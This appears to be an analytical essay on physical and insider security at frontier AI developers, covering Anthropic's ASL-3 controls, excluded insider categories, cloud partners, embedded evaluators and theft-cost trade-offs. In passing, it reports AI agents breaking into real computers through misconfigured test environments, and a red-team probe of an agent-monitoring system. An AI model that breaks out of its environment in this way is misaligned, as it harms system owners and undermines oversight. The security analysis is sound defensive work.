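OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. These people know how agencies recruit spies and which warning signs colleagues tend to miss, but they can't bring their old agencies' files with them. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities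 have already applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

The recorder at OpenAI did not prompt all of this, since Mahairas joined 13 months before anyone found it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any changes in response, apart from the camera it put in the conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

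### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists enough individual measures to examine in depth. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's own scale, with stronger protections for more dangerous models. They don't correspond exactly to RAND's security levels. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

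Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needs the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also began limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called this limit preliminary and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

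The report lists office break-ins to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment as a threat, and describes the defences only as "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management". Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still displays in its policy history, were more specific. They included regular sweeps for surveillance devices, searches for intruders and test break-ins.

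| Subject | Done | Promised or planned | Not stated in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Layered security, monitoring, guest management | Test break-ins (2024 plan) | Which rooms get extra protection |
| Devices | Managed laptops that run only approved software | Peripherals from vetted sources (2024 plan) | Rules for personal phones |
| Bug sweeps | – | Regular sweeps (2024 plan) | Whether sweeps take place |
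| Staff | Vetting and insider-risk monitoring, according to the company | Better protection against sophisticated insiders | Which jobs need which checks |
| Data centres | Security requirements for partners | Better physical security by July 2027 | Guards, doors or escorts at partners' sites |

### Which insiders and states it excludes

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once with known methods. It is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated" insiders, a term Anthropic defines by access rather than skill.

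| Person | Anthropic's category | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Basic insider | Yes |
| Researcher who can request temporary access | Sophisticated insider | No |
| Engineer with permanent access | Sophisticated insider | No |
| Any employee working for a foreign state | State-compromised insider | No |
| Cloud company's technician who can open the server | Depends on whether "access" includes physical access | Unclear |

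The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. Anthropic does have controls for these employees, since the two-person rule applies to everyone who uses the weights, but it doesn't claim that the controls would be enough.

Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. It widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Whatever the reason for the timing, the change made the standard easier to meet as it took effect.

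Anthropic excludes the strongest attackers on the grounds that further tests should confirm the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is sensible if the worry is biological weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps beginners. It is a weaker reason for excluding an insider, who could sell the weights to one of the criminal groups that ASL-3 is supposed to stop. RAND's experts rated bribery by such groups as likely to work. The argument also does not cover a state's other reasons for wanting the weights, such as helping its own AI industry.

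### What has replaced it

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind ASL-3 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 is now only a recommendation to the industry, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

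Its argument is that a careful developer that paused would fall behind, leaving the least careful to determine how fast the field moves. This argument is stronger for pausing than for security, because a company can guard a server hall and keep developing models. Stricter measures do slow research, though, such as the SL5 draft's rules for running code. A thief can also target whichever developer has the weakest protection, so one company's security spending protects its own models but does less for the public if its rivals spend nothing.

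Anthropic (2026) sets out more concrete aims in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, though under the policy these are public goals rather than hard commitments. On 19 October 2026, the company added data centre physical security to a list of improvements, a strong majority of which it aims to complete by 1 July 2027. The addition came ten days after the arrest at OpenAI, but Anthropic attributed it to its growing number of data centres. Anthropic also writes in the roadmap that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. On that forecast, the models for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could arrive months before the physical improvements are due.

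Anthropic has also built a prototype of its main systems as they would look under extreme security, including isolated networks. It originally planned to simulate physical controls too, but did not focus on them "in favor of other work". In May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Isolation makes physical controls more important because people then have to carry the data by hand.

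Anthropic also considered a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), but instead chose the isolated prototype and a method of checking that a model's answers come from the right weights. It may be working on vetting elsewhere.

### How far developers have got

Outside estimates are few and rough. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. That guess is now 18 months old. Thiergart knows the companies through the SL5 project, but called it a personal estimate and published no checklist to support it.

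ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document, reports that Anthropic believes no frontier developer, itself included, can withstand sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered flaws. If so, no frontier developer has reached SL4. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because a company has little to gain by understating its own security. Its view of competitors is less reliable because it can't inspect them.

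The August report lists ten controls for protecting weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly logins for privileged accounts. None covers building security. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The redactions deny attackers useful information but also stop outsiders from comparing the company's controls with RAND's lists.

### Computers in other companies' buildings

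Anthropic runs its models on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic's AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners*. It has therefore had to trust the guards and technicians of other companies, including Google, a direct competitor. In its work on confidential inference, Anthropic acknowledged that it would rely on its providers for physical security until the hardware could encrypt data shared with accelerators.

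The ASL-3 report requires partners to have equivalent controls and lists nine, including separate logins for different roles, audit logs, insider threat protections and "logical separation". Logical separation uses software to keep customers apart, so two customers can still share a machine or a room. Anthropic (2026) says on its *Transparency Hub* that companies hosting its data or infrastructure must also have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certificates. Certificates rarely cover bug sweeps or test break-ins, so the contract should name both separately.

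Using several providers protects a developer against a power cut or a price rise, but gives thieves more places to try. If three sites each have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding theft for a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three do is about 86 per cent. If one site's chance is only 80 per cent, the combined chance falls to 72 per cent. The developer gains most by improving the weakest site or by keeping the weights of its best models elsewhere. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

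A developer that owns its building can solve part of this problem by choosing the walls, guards and repair procedures, but it needs people who know how to manage them. A company that has always rented has little experience of this, so it has good reason to hire those people before the building opens.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

In July 2026, outside evaluators normally tested Anthropic's models over the internet, as ordinary customers do. In October the company gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI made agreements for embedded assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support such access.

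A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An outsider with only a customer account could hardly have done this testing.

Six carefully chosen evaluators add few insiders to those a developer already has. About 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. In April 2026, contractors at such vendors obtained a key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks, though they did not get the weights. The six evaluators are a smaller worry, but they may see research from many departments, which few employees do.

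A developer can limit the danger from outside evaluators by letting them read material but not copy it. Evaluators need to query models, examine records and interview staff, none of which requires the weights file. Giving six evaluators direct use of the weights would also take up more than a tenth of RAND's SL3 limit of 50 people, for little benefit. Evaluators should pass the same checks as employees and work on the developer's laptops, so that notes on training methods stay off other organisations' systems. Their access should end on a fixed date.

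Monitoring is more awkward because managers who can see which files an evaluator opens can guess what the evaluator will criticise and prepare a defence. The developer could have a separate security team hold the access records and release them only after an alarm. An outside firm could also do this, with less suspicion of bias.

METR now works inside two competing developers, so a spy who recruited the right person at METR might learn secrets from both. Sending different people to each company, and not having them share notes about its research, would reduce this risk. But it would also make it harder to compare the companies, and such comparisons are among the most useful things an evaluator can provide.

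When outside evaluators work on their own systems, security also depends on how they set those systems up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real computers because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. The company now requires outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use hardened environments without internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Evaluators who work at the developer's offices can use its test systems instead.

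### Are walls and guards the wrong thing to buy?

Critics of spending on physical security can point out that attackers have much cheaper methods. One is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $20, collecting them would cost $2,000. Hacking also requires no travel, rarely leads to arrest and is getting easier as models improve. On this view, all the money spent on bug sweeps should go to network security instead.

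But distillation produces an imitation, and it doesn't reveal a developer's plans or unpublished research. Defences against it are also improving. Anthropic now shortens and rewrites some of the intermediate text its newest public model produces. This clearly reduced what imitators gained in coding and hacking, though the company calls the protection "not yet highly robust". Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes routes such as distillation.

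The same reasoning applies to the different ways of stealing weights. A rational thief picks the cheapest one, so

cost of theft = min(cost of hacking, cost of recruiting an insider, cost of entering the building)

The table uses invented costs, in millions of dollars.

| Developer's defences | Hacking | Insider | Building | Cheapest theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Stronger network | 20 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
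| Stronger network and insider controls | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| All three | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the first row, spending on the building achieves nothing, as the critics say. In the second, the developer has made hacking ten times as expensive but theft only 1.5 times as expensive, because the thief switches to bribery. There is some evidence that attackers switch like this, since the Russian group in the Washington case turned to the office Wi-Fi after a second login step blocked it from getting in over the internet. But one case isn't enough to show how often or how soon attackers switch.

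The answer also depends on what the thief wants. Hacking is probably still the easiest way to steal weights from most developers, so they should fix their networks first. The critics' argument is much weaker for research ideas, which a thief can steal by recording a meeting.

Timing is the other reason not to wait. A company can tighten its network rules in days, but it can't easily move a wall, reroute a cooling pipe or add shielding once a hall is full of servers. The latest time to start is

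start date = date needed − lead time

If design and construction take three years, a hall that must withstand an attack by a state by January 2030 needs a specification by January 2027. By the time hacking is harder than physical intrusion, it may be too late to choose a different building. The critics are right about costly changes to existing offices, but not about cheap measures or buildings still being designed.

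### What to do first

It makes sense to start with cheap, quick measures, then move to those that need new contracts or equipment. Decisions about the next building should have a separate timetable, because the developer has to make them long before they produce results.

| When | Measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| This month | Find weights on laptops, spare drives and backups, and delete or encrypt them | Staff time |
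| | Compare the badge list with the staff list | A few hours |
| | Choose a few rooms for sensitive meetings; sweep them, cover their USB ports and keep phones outside | A hired sweep team, lockers, some inconvenience |
| | Switch off unused network ports near servers that hold weights | Staff time |
| This year | Require certificates from devices on every network port and on Wi-Fi | New equipment and exceptions for old machines |
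| | Inspect every server after someone opens it, before releasing the model key | Technicians |
| | Vet cleaners, guards and technicians according to what they can reach | Checks, legal advice, slower hiring |
| | Put escorts, test break-ins and notice of intrusions into data centre contracts | Higher rent |
| Before the next building | Plan separate halls, controlled entrances and routes for cables and pipes | Design work and construction |
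| | Decide how fast data may leave, and build the connection to match | Less freedom for researchers |
| | Ask chip makers for accelerators that protect weights from the rest of the server | Bargaining power and several years' notice |

Stray copies of the weights come first because they make every other measure less useful. Guarding a data centre does not protect the weights if the same file is on a researcher's laptop in a hotel. Badge lists are near the top because comparing them takes almost no effort.

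Bug sweeps are a much higher priority than radio shielding, because someone has already hidden a recorder in a developer's meeting room, while theft of a frontier model's weights by radio remains hypothetical. A developer putting up a new building can leave space for metal lining and filters and decide later whether to install them.

Vetting people takes longer than buying equipment, especially if they work for outside firms. Until the checks are complete, the developer can send cleaners into sensitive rooms in pairs, or during the day when staff are there.

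A small developer that rents all its computers can do everything in the first group this month. For the second group, the developer depends on the company it rents from, and it has the best chance to negotiate before signing or renewing the contract.
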